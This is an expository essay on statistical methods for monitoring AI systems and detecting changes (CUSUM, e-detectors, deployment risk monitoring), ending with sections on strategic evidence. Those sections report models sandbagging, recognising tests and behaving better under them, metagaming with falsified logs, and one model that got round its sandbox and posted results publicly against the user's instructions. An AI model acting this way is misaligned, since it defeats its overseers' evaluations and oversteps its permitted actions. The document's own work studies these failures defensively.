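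The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change, where CUSUM keeps only the most favourable one. Its statistic R starts at zero, and each result updates it as follows:

new R = likelihood ratio of the latest result × (old R + 1)

In betting terms, someone gives the evaluator a dollar before every test, and she stakes everything she has on a change having occurred. If there has been no change, her bets gain nothing on average, so her expected wealth after *n* tests is *n* dollars. Likewise, her expected wealth when she raises an alarm equals the expected number of tests up to that point. If she waits until she has at least 1,000 dollars to raise the alarm, she must therefore have run at least 1,000 tests on average.

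*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) turns this argument into a general method. An e-detector is a nonnegative statistic. If no change has occurred, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations made by then. Summing e-processes that start at successive times gives an e-detector. If the evaluator raises an alarm when the e-detector reaches 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations when there is no change. The results before a change don't have to be independent or come from one distribution, so the evaluator can define the normal state as "each test has at most a 1% chance of failing, given the past" and keep choosing her own cases. The version of Zhou and colleagues' audit that spreads its bets over starting times draws on the same idea.

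Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with eight seasons of basketball results from the Cleveland Cavaliers. They set the alarm threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons, before a false alarm. The detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. They assumed only that no game's margin would exceed 80 points, a generous limit, and needed no model of how the scores varied.

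The guarantee can be very loose for CUSUM. With an alarm threshold of 20, it ensures an average of only at least 20 tests before a false alarm, but the true average in the running example is 1,130. An evaluator who knows the normal failure rate should therefore calculate the threshold directly. When both distributions are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay of any procedure with the same average time to a false alarm. When the normal state is uncertain or shifting, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version, which has the same guarantee and reaches any given threshold at least as early as CUSUM.

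The threshold must be high enough that passes alone don't raise an alarm. In the running example, a long run of passes takes R towards 23.75, so a threshold of 20 would raise an alarm after 45 passes with no failures. With a threshold of 1,000, three failures in a row after a long run of passes are enough to raise an alarm, while CUSUM would need at least five.

### Why the guarantee concerns time

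Wald's test limits the probability of a false alarm, whereas CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts limit only how often false alarms occur. To catch a change quickly whenever it happens, a monitor has to respond to some short pattern of results, such as two failures in a row. An acceptable system will eventually produce that pattern, so a false alarm is certain in the end. With an alarm threshold of 20, CUSUM has a nearly 60% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 tests.

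Shin and colleagues describe a way to limit the probability of a false alarm as well. The evaluator splits one initial dollar among all possible starting times, instead of giving each a new dollar. The chance that she ever raises a false alarm is then at most α, but she has less to bet on late changes. If the share for starting time *j* is 1/(j(j + 1)), the bet that begins at test 1,000 has to grow by a factor of about 20 million. At the average rate of growth for a 5% failure rate, this takes about 407 tests, compared with 73 for a full dollar. For a change after a million tests, it takes about 742.

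A limit on the probability of error makes sense for a one-off approval, but for a monitor that runs for years, occasional false alarms are usually better than a detection delay that keeps growing. Raising the CUSUM threshold tenfold makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer and adds about 56 tests to the average delay.

### Monitoring a model in use

Many changes in the inputs to a deployed model do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the model's risk, meaning its average loss, and ignore other changes. Their method works as follows:

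1. Measure the risk on held-out data from before deployment and calculate an upper confidence bound.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as an increase of 5 percentage points in the error rate.
3. After each new labelled result, update a lower confidence bound on the risk in use. This bound has to stay valid under continuous monitoring.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the earlier upper bound plus the tolerance.

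If the risk stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the level the user chooses, such as 5%. The user does not need to model how the inputs might change, but someone has to supply the true labels, which can arrive late. For a language model, that means grading a sample of the answers it gives in deployment.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a network's error rate increases by more than 10 percentage points. They trained the network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it blurred, shifted and scribbled-over versions. Only the shifted digits consistently triggered the alarm, although they arguably look the least damaged to a human. On photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would have raised many needless alarms.

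When the risk drifts, the method tracks its average since monitoring began, so old results can again hide a change. Suppose a model fails on 1% of its first 1,000 requests and on 5% of those that follow, and the user tolerates a rate of 2%. The running average doesn't pass 2% until after 333 further requests, and the monitor still needs enough evidence to establish the increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest a remedy that dates back to the statistician Gary Lorden, which involves starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of the tests rejects. This replaces the upper limit on the probability of a false alarm with a lower limit on the average time until one occurs.

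*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps the running average and the limit on false alarms, and uses predicted labels to make up for a shortage of true ones. That would help an evaluator who can have people grade only a few answers. But a change in the model may change how accurate the predictions are, so she still needs some true labels from after the change.

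### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An evaluator who can still query the old version of a model can test for a change without knowing the old version's failure rate in advance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that sends each prompt to both versions and scores both answers for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, bets on how the two versions' scores differ. If the versions behave alike, the bets gain nothing on average. The evaluator declares a change when her wealth reaches 20.

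The method was tested on three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, whose safety training had been removed by further fine-tuning. The fine-tuning produced ten altered checkpoints of each model. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when each original model was compared with itself.

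The evaluator needs more tests if she doesn't know the old version's failure rate. In the running example, suppose that the old version fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 5%, and that their failures are unrelated. Even with the best possible stake, she needs about 200 prompts at the average rate of growth, each sent to both versions. If she knew the old rate, she would need about 73 tests of the new version.

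Richter and colleagues also let the user tolerate small differences. The test then divides the evaluator's wealth by exp(ε) after every prompt, where ε is the tolerated distance between the two distributions of scores. With ε at 0.01, the test needs about 620 prompts instead of 200. With ε at 0.02, the deduction exceeds the best possible gain, so her wealth shrinks even though the failure rates differ by 4 percentage points. The proof that the test eventually detects any difference larger than ε assumes that the gains from betting exceed the deduction, which may not be true when failures are rare.

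The deduction also makes the test slower to detect an update that arrives partway through an audit. With ε at 0.01, 100 prompts on which the versions behaved alike reduce her wealth to about 37% of what it was, and she needs roughly another 200 prompts to recover the loss. She can avoid this by restarting the audit regularly or by turning the bets into an e-detector.

### When the test itself changes

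METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, revised its best-known measurement while models were improving quickly. This measurement, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or scoring that models could easily exploit. At the same time, METR moved from its own evaluation software to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework.

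A new model's score on the new suite can differ from an old model's score on the old suite because of the model, the tasks or the software. Running the same models on both suites, each with its own software, helps separate these causes. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with the new suite and software, and each estimate changed somewhat. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its results, keeps the two versions separate. Models can be rerun to compare versions only while they are still available.

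A later correction changed the results even though the models and tasks stayed the same. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a mistake in regularization (a statistical technique that restrains extreme estimates) had inflated the results. Fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The results had become more sensitive to modelling choices because the best models were completing most of the suite, leaving few tasks that could show their limits.

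This error was larger for recent models, so it made progress look faster than it was. An error that affected all models equally would not have changed the trend. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth in METR's updated estimates at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At a tenfold pace, a 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress. If the cut applied in full to the last model in a two-year series and not at all to the first, the estimated growth would fall from tenfold to 8.9-fold a year. The estimates would still show that progress had sped up, but forecasts of the month in which a model reaches a given threshold would change.

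How an evaluator can repair a sequential test depends on what she has kept. If the grading or analysis was wrong, she can use the saved answers to correct every score and recalculate the total from the first test. New tasks or better elicitation require new runs. If a model passed a test that turns out to have been too easy to exploit, she should remove that result from the total, because an acceptable model and a dangerous one were about equally likely to pass.

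When usage changes over time, evaluators need instead to keep the requests fixed and vary the models. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes having different models continue the same de-identified conversations from real use, so that a change in what users ask isn't mistaken for a change in the model. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. A fixed set of conversations can still end up measuring something different, because later models may recognise as artificial what earlier models treated as real.

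### How much a predecessor's record may count

The strictest policy resets the total to zero for every new version. Each version then gets the full protection of Wald's test, but an acceptable version needs about 113 tests on average. At that rate, a developer who produces a checkpoint every week would run close to 6,000 tests a year for this one kind of failure.

An evaluator who instead discounts the old results, for example by counting each old pass as half a pass, also needs to cap the total credit they provide. Without a cap, 1,000 straight passes by the predecessor would count as 500 for its successor, which would then need no testing. But no number of passes by the predecessor can show what the update did. The cap depends on how sure the evaluator is that the update made nothing worse.

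Suppose an evaluator knows that the old version was acceptable, and believes with probability *c* that the new one is too. Before any testing, the odds that the new version is acceptable are then c/(1 − c). At 75% confidence, those odds are equivalent to the evidence from about 27 straight passes, and at 90% about 53. At 95% they are 19 to 1, equivalent to the evidence from a whole clearance run. If she approves a new checkpoint without testing because it is "almost certainly no worse", she is relying on her judgement in place of all that evidence.

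Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, analyse such claims for safety-critical software, like the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Regulators already accept informal versions of these claims. In the United States, a medical device can qualify for simplified approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Littlewood and colleagues require only a few beliefs, such as the confidence *c* that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. Of all the probability distributions that fit those beliefs, they use the one with the worst expected failure rate after the new system has passed its tests.

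In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11%. It falls to 0.5% after ten passed tests and to about 0.104% after 1,000, but no number of passes brings it below 0.1%. The assessor hasn't said how far below 1 in 1,000 the old system's failure rate might be, so the worst case assumes it is only just below. The limit disappears if she can justify some probability that the old system never fails. Assigning such a probability can be reasonable for simple protection software, but hardly for a language model with a known failure rate of 1%.

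Their most surprising result concerns an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse. It seems cautious for her to take her beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one, as if there had been no improvement. In fact this can be too optimistic. The table uses one of their examples, in which the old system's expected failure rate is about 1,000 per million demands. The second column follows from the standard Bayesian formula, and the other two are the worst cases that Littlewood and colleagues calculated:

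| Passes by the new system | Old beliefs reused | Certain that it is no worse | 90% sure that it is no worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

The figures are expected failures per million demands. Passing the tests can be weaker evidence of reliability for an improved system than for one that is much the same as before. A very unreliable system that stayed much the same would soon fail a test, but an update could improve it just enough to pass the tests while it still fails too often.

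The grounds for believing that a new system is "no worse" than the old one also matter. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that under the safety standard IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin reliability, and they compare several grounds for claiming improvement. A better development process supports a claim about its products in general, but any one product may be an exception. Fixing known bugs supports a claim about the particular system, but fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. The strongest case is an added safety monitor that can only step in to prevent failures, because every failure of the new system would then also have been a failure of the old one.

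By that standard, testers have good grounds for carrying over a model's record on harmful answers after adding a separate filter that can only block its answers. They have much weaker grounds after further training, because it can alter the response to any request. Richter and colleagues cite earlier findings that even narrow or seemingly harmless fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in undesirable ways.

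### When to test again

New weights, tools, system prompts and graders are deliberate changes, so if the developer reports them, the evaluator doesn't need a statistical alarm to detect them. She can reset or discount the running total the same day. For unannounced changes, she can test at fixed intervals or monitor continuously.

Suppose an unannounced update raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%. An evaluator who repeats Wald's test every three months uses about 450 tests a year while the system stays acceptable, but an average of six or seven weeks pass between the update and the next test. A CUSUM monitor that runs ten tests a day with an alarm threshold of 20 detects the change in about six days. It uses 3,650 tests a year and raises about three false alarms. The evaluator can combine the two methods by running a full Wald test on fresh data after each alarm. The results that set off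 the alarm shouldn't count in that test, because they were selected for being unusually bad.

Training is a harder case, because the model changes at every step. OpenAI reports in a post that it tracks flags for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The post includes no threshold or error rate for those decisions. CUSUM would suit the task in principle, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so their flags may come in bursts. A chart designed for independent flags would then raise false alarms more often than intended. The tasks also change during training, so flags may rise because the tasks got harder, not because the model got worse.

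A monitor also can't catch failures that nobody thought to score. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction in their sandbox (the closed environment in which they run), but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted its results to a public GitHub repository, although the user had told it to post them only to Slack. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour.

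OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, improved the model's training and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work on the kinds of failure already seen, but much weaker evidence about new kinds, because it only included situations in which the model had already failed.

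## Evidence produced by a party with a stake in the verdict

Evidence is strategic when the distribution of results depends on the test and on the consequences of its verdict. Chance, a faulty grader, an unannounced update that changes the model's failure rate, or a refusal that affects later turns of a conversation can also distort results, but each would do so in the same way if nothing depended on the verdict.

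The party with the stake may be the developer, who decides what to run and report, or the model itself. A model doesn't need a human-like motive to hide its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that this behavior could come from careless training, deliberate training to mislead evaluators, or the model's own strategic reasoning.

An evaluator can look for strategic evidence by keeping the questions fixed and changing the consequences. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes such a comparison, made while training its o3 model. The researchers told the model in one version of a test that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other that scoring below the threshold would block it. During training, signs of evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning rose significantly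 only in the first version, where the model had a reason to score badly. Noise or drift would have affected both versions alike. However, the comparison concerns the model's written reasoning, not its scores.

### Awareness, sandbagging and good behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it always would, or it may misjudge what the test rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

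OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for any reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that goes outside the task's story. One of its tests pushed a model hard towards a goal and gave it a chance to falsify logs. Late in o3's training on capabilities, 54.9% of samples contained metagaming and 95.2% contained misaligned actions. If the two figures describe the same samples, at least half contained both behaviors.

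Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, matters most in capability tests, which measure what a system can do. Success in such a test is hard to fake, apart from luck or leaked answers, but a system that fails may either lack the ability or have it and not use it.

Conduct tests measure what a system tends to do, but the system may behave better during a test than it would in real use. A pass shows that the system can behave well, but the evaluator wants to know whether it will do so in real use. In both kinds of test, a reassuring result is more ambiguous than a worrying one.

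Taylor and colleagues distinguish two ways to deal with sandbagging. An evaluator can try to recover the model's full performance, whatever was holding it back (elicitation), or try to establish whether the model was sandbagging (detection). Detection has to avoid both flagging benign models and missing sandbagging ones. In the paper's exercise, a team of auditors couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of model apart.

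### Recognition in the running example

Suppose a dangerous system fails on 5% of real requests. It recognises a share *r* of the tests and never fails on those, and it fails on 5% of the others. Its failure rate in testing is then

5% × (1 − r)

An acceptable system fails on 1% of requests in tests and in use. Wald's total does not drift on average when the failure rate is about 2.5%, so it stops moving towards the correct verdict when *r* is about 0.5.

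The third column below gives the exact chance that the ordinary test clears the dangerous system. The last column shows how many straight passes an evaluator would need if she knew *r* and used the correct likelihood:

| Recognition rate r | Failure rate in tests | False clearances | Passes needed if she knows r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 5.0% | 72 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 13.5% | 96 |
| 0.4 | 3% | 36% | 145 |
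| 0.5 | 2.5% | 54% | 193 |
| 0.6 | 2% | 74% | 291 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 97% | never |

At *r* = 0.5, the total drifts in neither direction and takes about 160 tests on average to cross a threshold by chance. Above 0.5, it drifts towards clearance, so stricter thresholds increase false clearances. If the evaluator doubles both thresholds on the log scale when *r* is 0.6, false clearances rise from 74% to about 85%. With Markov-dependent results, she could compensate for the wrong likelihood by moving the thresholds outwards, but only because the total still drifted in the right direction.

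At *r* = 0.8, the dangerous system's results have the same distribution as an acceptable system's. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 1 after every sequence of results, and no analysis of the results can distinguish the two systems better than guessing, however many tests the evaluator runs.

When *r* is above 0.8, the dangerous system looks better than the acceptable one. At *r* = 1, the dangerous system never fails a test. An evaluator who knew this could treat a single failure as proof of safety, but that rule would reward systems for failing.

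### What changes if the assumptions change

Suppose that the dangerous system in the model above instead behaves like an acceptable one on tests it recognises, failing 1% of them. Its failure rate in testing is then 5% − 4% × *r*. The drift now falls to zero when *r* is about 0.63, and the two systems become indistinguishable only if the dangerous one recognises every test.

It matters much more whether acceptable systems also behave better when they recognise a test. If both kinds of system recognise the same share *r* of tests and never fail those, the acceptable system fails 1% × (1 − *r*) of all tests and the dangerous one fails 5% × (1 − *r*). The dangerous system is still five times as likely to fail. With *r* at 0.8, an evaluator who knows this can clear a system after 366 straight passes, whereas before she could never clear one. But she has to know that *r* is the same for both,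 which she can't learn from the test results.

An average recognition rate can also be badly misleading, because the effect on the results depends on the share of would-be failures that recognition prevents. If the system recognises 80% of the tests it would otherwise have failed, and none of the others, it recognises only 4% of all tests, but the effect on the results is the same as with *r* at 0.8.

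A system may also recognise all the tests together, for instance because they share a format. Suppose a dangerous system has a 50% chance of recognising the whole battery. If it then behaves exactly like an acceptable system, the tests share a blind spot, and the evidence for safety can never exceed 2 to 1. If it instead never fails a recognised test, straight passes are even weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety peaks at about 1.22 after 28 passes. It then falls because a dangerous system that has passed this many tests has probably recognised the battery, which makes it slightly more likely than an acceptable system to pass the next one. After 72 straight passes the ratio is 0.95, so a perfect record counts very slightly against the system. A failure, however, would show that the system hadn't recognised the battery, and one failure in 100 tests favours safety by about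 24 to 1.

The analysis so far assumes that the system never mistakes real use for a test. If it makes that mistake on a share *s* of real requests and behaves well there too, its failure rate in use is multiplied by 1 − *s*. If *s* equals *r*, the share of test requests it recognizes as tests, the test measures the failure rate in use correctly, even when both shares are high. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. That suggests a small *s*, but a search of written reasoning misses cases where the model takes a request for a test without writing that down.

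Recognising a test can also make a model's conduct look worse, since the model might treat an artificial scenario as a game in which nothing it does has consequences. Suppose an acceptable system recognises 20% of tests, and fails 21% of those and 1% of the rest. Its failure rate in testing is 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1%, or 5%. Wald's test will reject the system 95% of the time, although it fails on only 1% of real requests.

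### An agent who can fail on purpose

Economists have studied tests in which the person being tested can choose to do badly. *Optimal adaptive testing* (Deb and Stewart, 2018) models a principal who gives an agent a fixed number of tasks and can choose each one based on earlier results. The agent's type, which only he knows, determines his highest chance of success on each task, θ. He picks an effort level *a* between 0 and 1, which the principal can't see, and succeeds with probability *a*θ. Effort doesn't reduce his payoff. The agent wants to pass the test, while the principal wants to pass good types and fail bad ones.

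An adaptive test gives the agent a reason to fail on purpose even when he wants to pass, because a failure now may lead to easier tasks later. Deb and Stewart compare this to a job candidate who pretends not to know something to avoid follow-up questions.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this reason disappears. It requires group monotonicity, which means that no bad type is better than any good type at any task. It also requires one task to be more informative than all the others, which roughly means that adding noise to its results could reproduce those of any other task. The principal then does best to assign that task every time and pass the agent if his successes exceed a cutoff. Since the agent's best response is to try his hardest throughout, the principal learns as much as she would from an agent who did not act strategically.

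Without group monotonicity, the most informative task can be useless. In one of Deb and Stewart's examples, there are two good types and one bad type:

| Type | Prior probability | Best success rate on task A | Best success rate on task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, first kind | 0.3 | 50% | 35% |
| Good, second kind | 0.2 | 20% | 50% |
| Bad | 0.5 | 40% | 40% |

Task A is more informative than task B, but on average good types succeed on it 38% of the time and the bad type 40%, so the principal would like to pass agents who fail it. If she does, every agent fails on purpose and she learns nothing. On task B, good types succeed 41% of the time on average, so she can reward success and learn a little.

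Whether the theorem applies to a conduct test depends on why the dangerous system fails. If good behaviour counts as success, a dangerous system that can't always tell which requests are harmful may be unable to succeed more than 95% of the time, while an acceptable system can manage 99%. Group monotonicity then holds, and strategic behaviour doesn't make the evaluator worse off. But if the dangerous system could behave perfectly and doesn't in real use, the two systems don't differ in ability. The agent's type represents only ability in this model, so the model doesn't distinguish them.

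Strategic behaviour is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator wants to stop the more able system. Deb and Stewart's model implies that such a test can't work on its own if both the more able and the less able system want clearance. The more able system can match any success rate that the less able one can produce on a task, so its best chance of clearance is at least as high in any test, adaptive or not.

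This setting is a worst case, since the agent knows how the principal chooses tasks and reaches her verdict, controls his success rate exactly, and cares only about passing. An AI model may lack that knowledge or control, or have no preference about the verdict. Deb and Stewart show how much the preference matters with an example in which the bad type would rather fail. The principal can then give a task on which both types could succeed 90% of the time. The good type tries and the bad type deliberately fails, so she can tell them apart almost perfectly from the result. A tester can't assume that an AI model has such preferences.

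### Forecasters who pass without knowledge

In a second body of theory, a forecaster announces the probability of the next outcome each period, and a tester later checks the forecasts against what happened. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proves that if a test accepts a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, someone can produce forecasts that pass it on every possible sequence of outcomes.

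The proof applies the minimax theorem to a game in which nature picks the probabilities and the forecaster tries to pass the test. If the forecaster knew how nature was picking them, he could report the resulting probabilities and pass. The minimax theorem implies that he also has a randomised strategy that does as well without knowing anything about nature's choice.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple case in which the tester only checks that the average forecast is close to the observed frequency. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass by starting at 50%, then announcing 100% whenever his forecasts so far have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. His accumulated error never exceeds half an event, so after 100 periods his average forecast is off by at most half a percentage point.

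Better tests run into the same problem. Olszewski and Sandroni prove the general result for tests with two properties:

- They accept the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the data.
- They use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, and ignore what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.

An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass any such test with probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes, however much data the tester collects. Shmaya extended this result to all Borel tests, a very broad class.

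The tester can avoid this result by dropping one of the premises. She can require the forecaster to submit a complete theory in advance, including predictions for histories that may never occur. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that accepts the truth and that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Alternatively, the tester can restrict the processes she considers possible.

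In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) works out which restrictions are enough when the test must decide in finite time. Without restrictions, even a likelihood-ratio test can fail. Suppose the forecaster passes if he gave the observed sequence a higher probability than some fixed benchmark did. He can start with the benchmark's probabilities, pick one sequence at random, set its probability to zero, and spread the amount removed over all the others. He then fails only if that sequence occurs. With ten yes-or-no outcomes, he passes more than 99.9% of the time without knowing anything about them.

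Pomatto's condition involves a Bayesian observer who spreads her belief over the permitted processes and predicts with their average. The forecasts are testable if she can spread her belief so that this average differs sharply from every permitted process. Pomatto measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between two processes' probabilities for the same event.

For example, forecasts are testable if they must come from processes with a constant failure rate. Each such process has one long-run rate, and an observer who spreads her belief evenly over all rates gives zero probability to any particular one, so the distance between her forecasts and those of any single process is as large as possible. For a given sample size, the optimal test compares the forecaster with this observer and accepts him if his forecasts gave the observed data a higher probability than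 hers did.

Suppose an AI developer announces each month how often it expects its model to fail, and an evaluator checks whether the forecasts are right on average. A developer that knows nothing about its model could pass by adjusting each forecast to make up for the previous month's error. The evaluator should therefore ask in advance for the whole set of predictions, including what the developer expects after particular kinds of incident.

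The analogy fails for the tested model, because nature determines the outcomes in these theorems, whereas a model produces its own. The theorems also don't show that a forecaster can defeat Wald's test. If the only permitted failure rates are 1% and 5%, an ignorant forecaster can guess the right one half the time, so the forecast is poor evidence of expertise. But an evaluator with honest, independent results can work out the rate herself, without a forecaster.

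### A sponsor who decides when to stop

Wald assumed that one statistician pays for the data, decides when to stop and makes the final decision. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits these roles. An informer, such as a drug company, pays for research and profits from approval whether the drug is good or bad. An evaluator gains if she approves a good drug and loses if she approves a bad one. Both start with the same belief about the drug and see every result.

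They compare three arrangements, which roughly follow the history of American drug regulation:

- The informer has authority. He stops when he likes and makes one take-it-or-leave-it request for approval.
- The evaluator can always ask for more research, but neither side can commit to a policy.
- The evaluator commits in advance to the standard that the evidence must meet.

If research is free and delay doesn't hurt him, an informer with authority never gives up on a system while approval is still possible. He stops as soon as the evaluator would rather approve than reject. Suppose she initially gives a system a 40% chance of being acceptable and will approve at 50%. Her expected belief must stay at 40%, so her belief reaches 50% with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%. She approves every acceptable system and two thirds of the dangerous ones.

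This is mostly due to the low standard, not the informer's control over when testing stops. If the decision-maker starts from even odds and requires 95% confidence, her belief reaches that level with probability 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%. The informer then gets a dangerous system approved only 1 time in 19. Ville's inequality guarantees this limit even when the informer stops testing for commercial reasons.

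When the informer pays for research and others share the benefit of the information, he stops too early from society's point of view, and good products go unapproved. A high standard discourages him further. Henry and Ottaviani show that an evaluator who can commit to a standard in advance chooses a more lenient one than she otherwise would, and that both sides gain. If research costs or losses from delay are high enough, giving the informer authority can be best for society, because he keeps testing for longer after bad news.

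Applying that last conclusion to AI requires care. The conclusion depends on weighting the informer's profit and the evaluator's losses equally. It also assumes that the informer starts with no private knowledge, while a developer may know from its own trials which tests its model fails.

### What the developer reports

The arrangement also depends on the evaluator seeing every result. Suppose a developer may rerun Wald's test on fresh cases and show her only a run that ended in clearance. If the developer is allowed one run, an acceptable system is about 19 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce a clearance. With five attempts, the ratio falls to 4.4, and with 14 it is under 2. An evaluator who doesn't know the number of attempts can't calculate the ratio, and she can't recover that number by correcting the reported run. She needs a complete log, a plan registered in advance, or control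 of the testing.

Readers may also draw the wrong conclusions from such reports. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment on strategic sample selection. Some participants played researchers, who could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and others played evaluators, who decided whether to grant approval. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly.

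An evaluator could also pay for accurate reports. *A principal–agent model of sequential testing* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2012) studies an agent whose employer can observe neither his effort nor his findings. Under the best contract, he is paid only if his reports match the truth. An AI evaluator could use such a contract only if the truth later becomes known, and for a dangerous system it might become known through the harm the evaluator was trying to prevent.

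A developer can also report all its results and still overstate what they show. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can affect a safety argument that a company writes about its own model. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The review took six people about four person-months.

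For each claim, the reviewers considered whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, the same comparison used in Wald's test. They found moderate evidence that the model did poorly on these particular tests, but weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment, partly because Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging.

Barrett and colleagues decided against publishing numerical likelihood ratios because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing. They also praised Google DeepMind for thoughtful evaluations and for making them public, since outsiders couldn't have done the review otherwise.

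### Tests against a bounded adversary

If an adversary can change the results without limit, testing is pointless. Statisticians therefore assume a limit on what the adversary can change and look for a test that works against anything within it. In 1965, Peter Huber published a robust version of the probability ratio test that allows a share ε of the observations to come from any distribution. His test limits how much any one observation can count, so a few bad observations can't decide the verdict.

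In the running example, with ε at 1%, contamination can raise an acceptable system's failure rate to 1.99% and lower a dangerous one's to 4.95%. At these closest possible rates, a failure multiplies the evidence of danger by about 2.5 instead of 5, and clearance takes 97 straight passes. With ε at 3%, clearance takes 320 straight passes. Once ε reaches about 3.8%, the two ranges of failure rates meet and no test can separate them.

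That limit is far smaller than the 80% in the recognition model, because Huber's contamination can add failures to an acceptable system's record as well as remove them from a dangerous one's. When acceptable systems fail only 1% of the time, a few added failures make a large difference. An evaluator who can rule out added failures, for example by checking each reported failure by hand, can tolerate much more contamination.

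*Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2013) considers an adversary who chooses the distribution of each observation after seeing all the earlier ones. Each hypothesis has its own set of distributions from which the adversary can choose, and the tester knows both sets. The sets must be closed and convex, which means that they include their boundaries and every mixture of their members.

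They prove that under these conditions, adapting doesn't help the adversary in the long run. As the sample grows, the best achievable error rate shrinks at the same exponential rate as it would for independent observations from the two closest members of the sets. A likelihood-ratio test between those two members achieves this rate. The theorem covers tests of a fixed size with a finite number of possible outcomes, and has a version for each way of balancing the two errors.

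One step of the proof also justifies worst-case scoring in sequential testing, as for a Markov chain with an unknown correlation. Suppose the evaluator knows that *r* is at most 0.5 on every test. The failure rates of a dangerous and an acceptable system are then closest at 2.5% and 1%, so she multiplies the evidence of danger by 2.5 for a failure and by 0.975/0.99 for a pass. With the usual thresholds, each error rate is at most 5.26%, even if recognition varies with earlier results. Clearing a system takes 193 tests even if it passes them all. By Wald's formula, an acceptable system needs about 445 tests on average, compared with 107 when there is no recognition.

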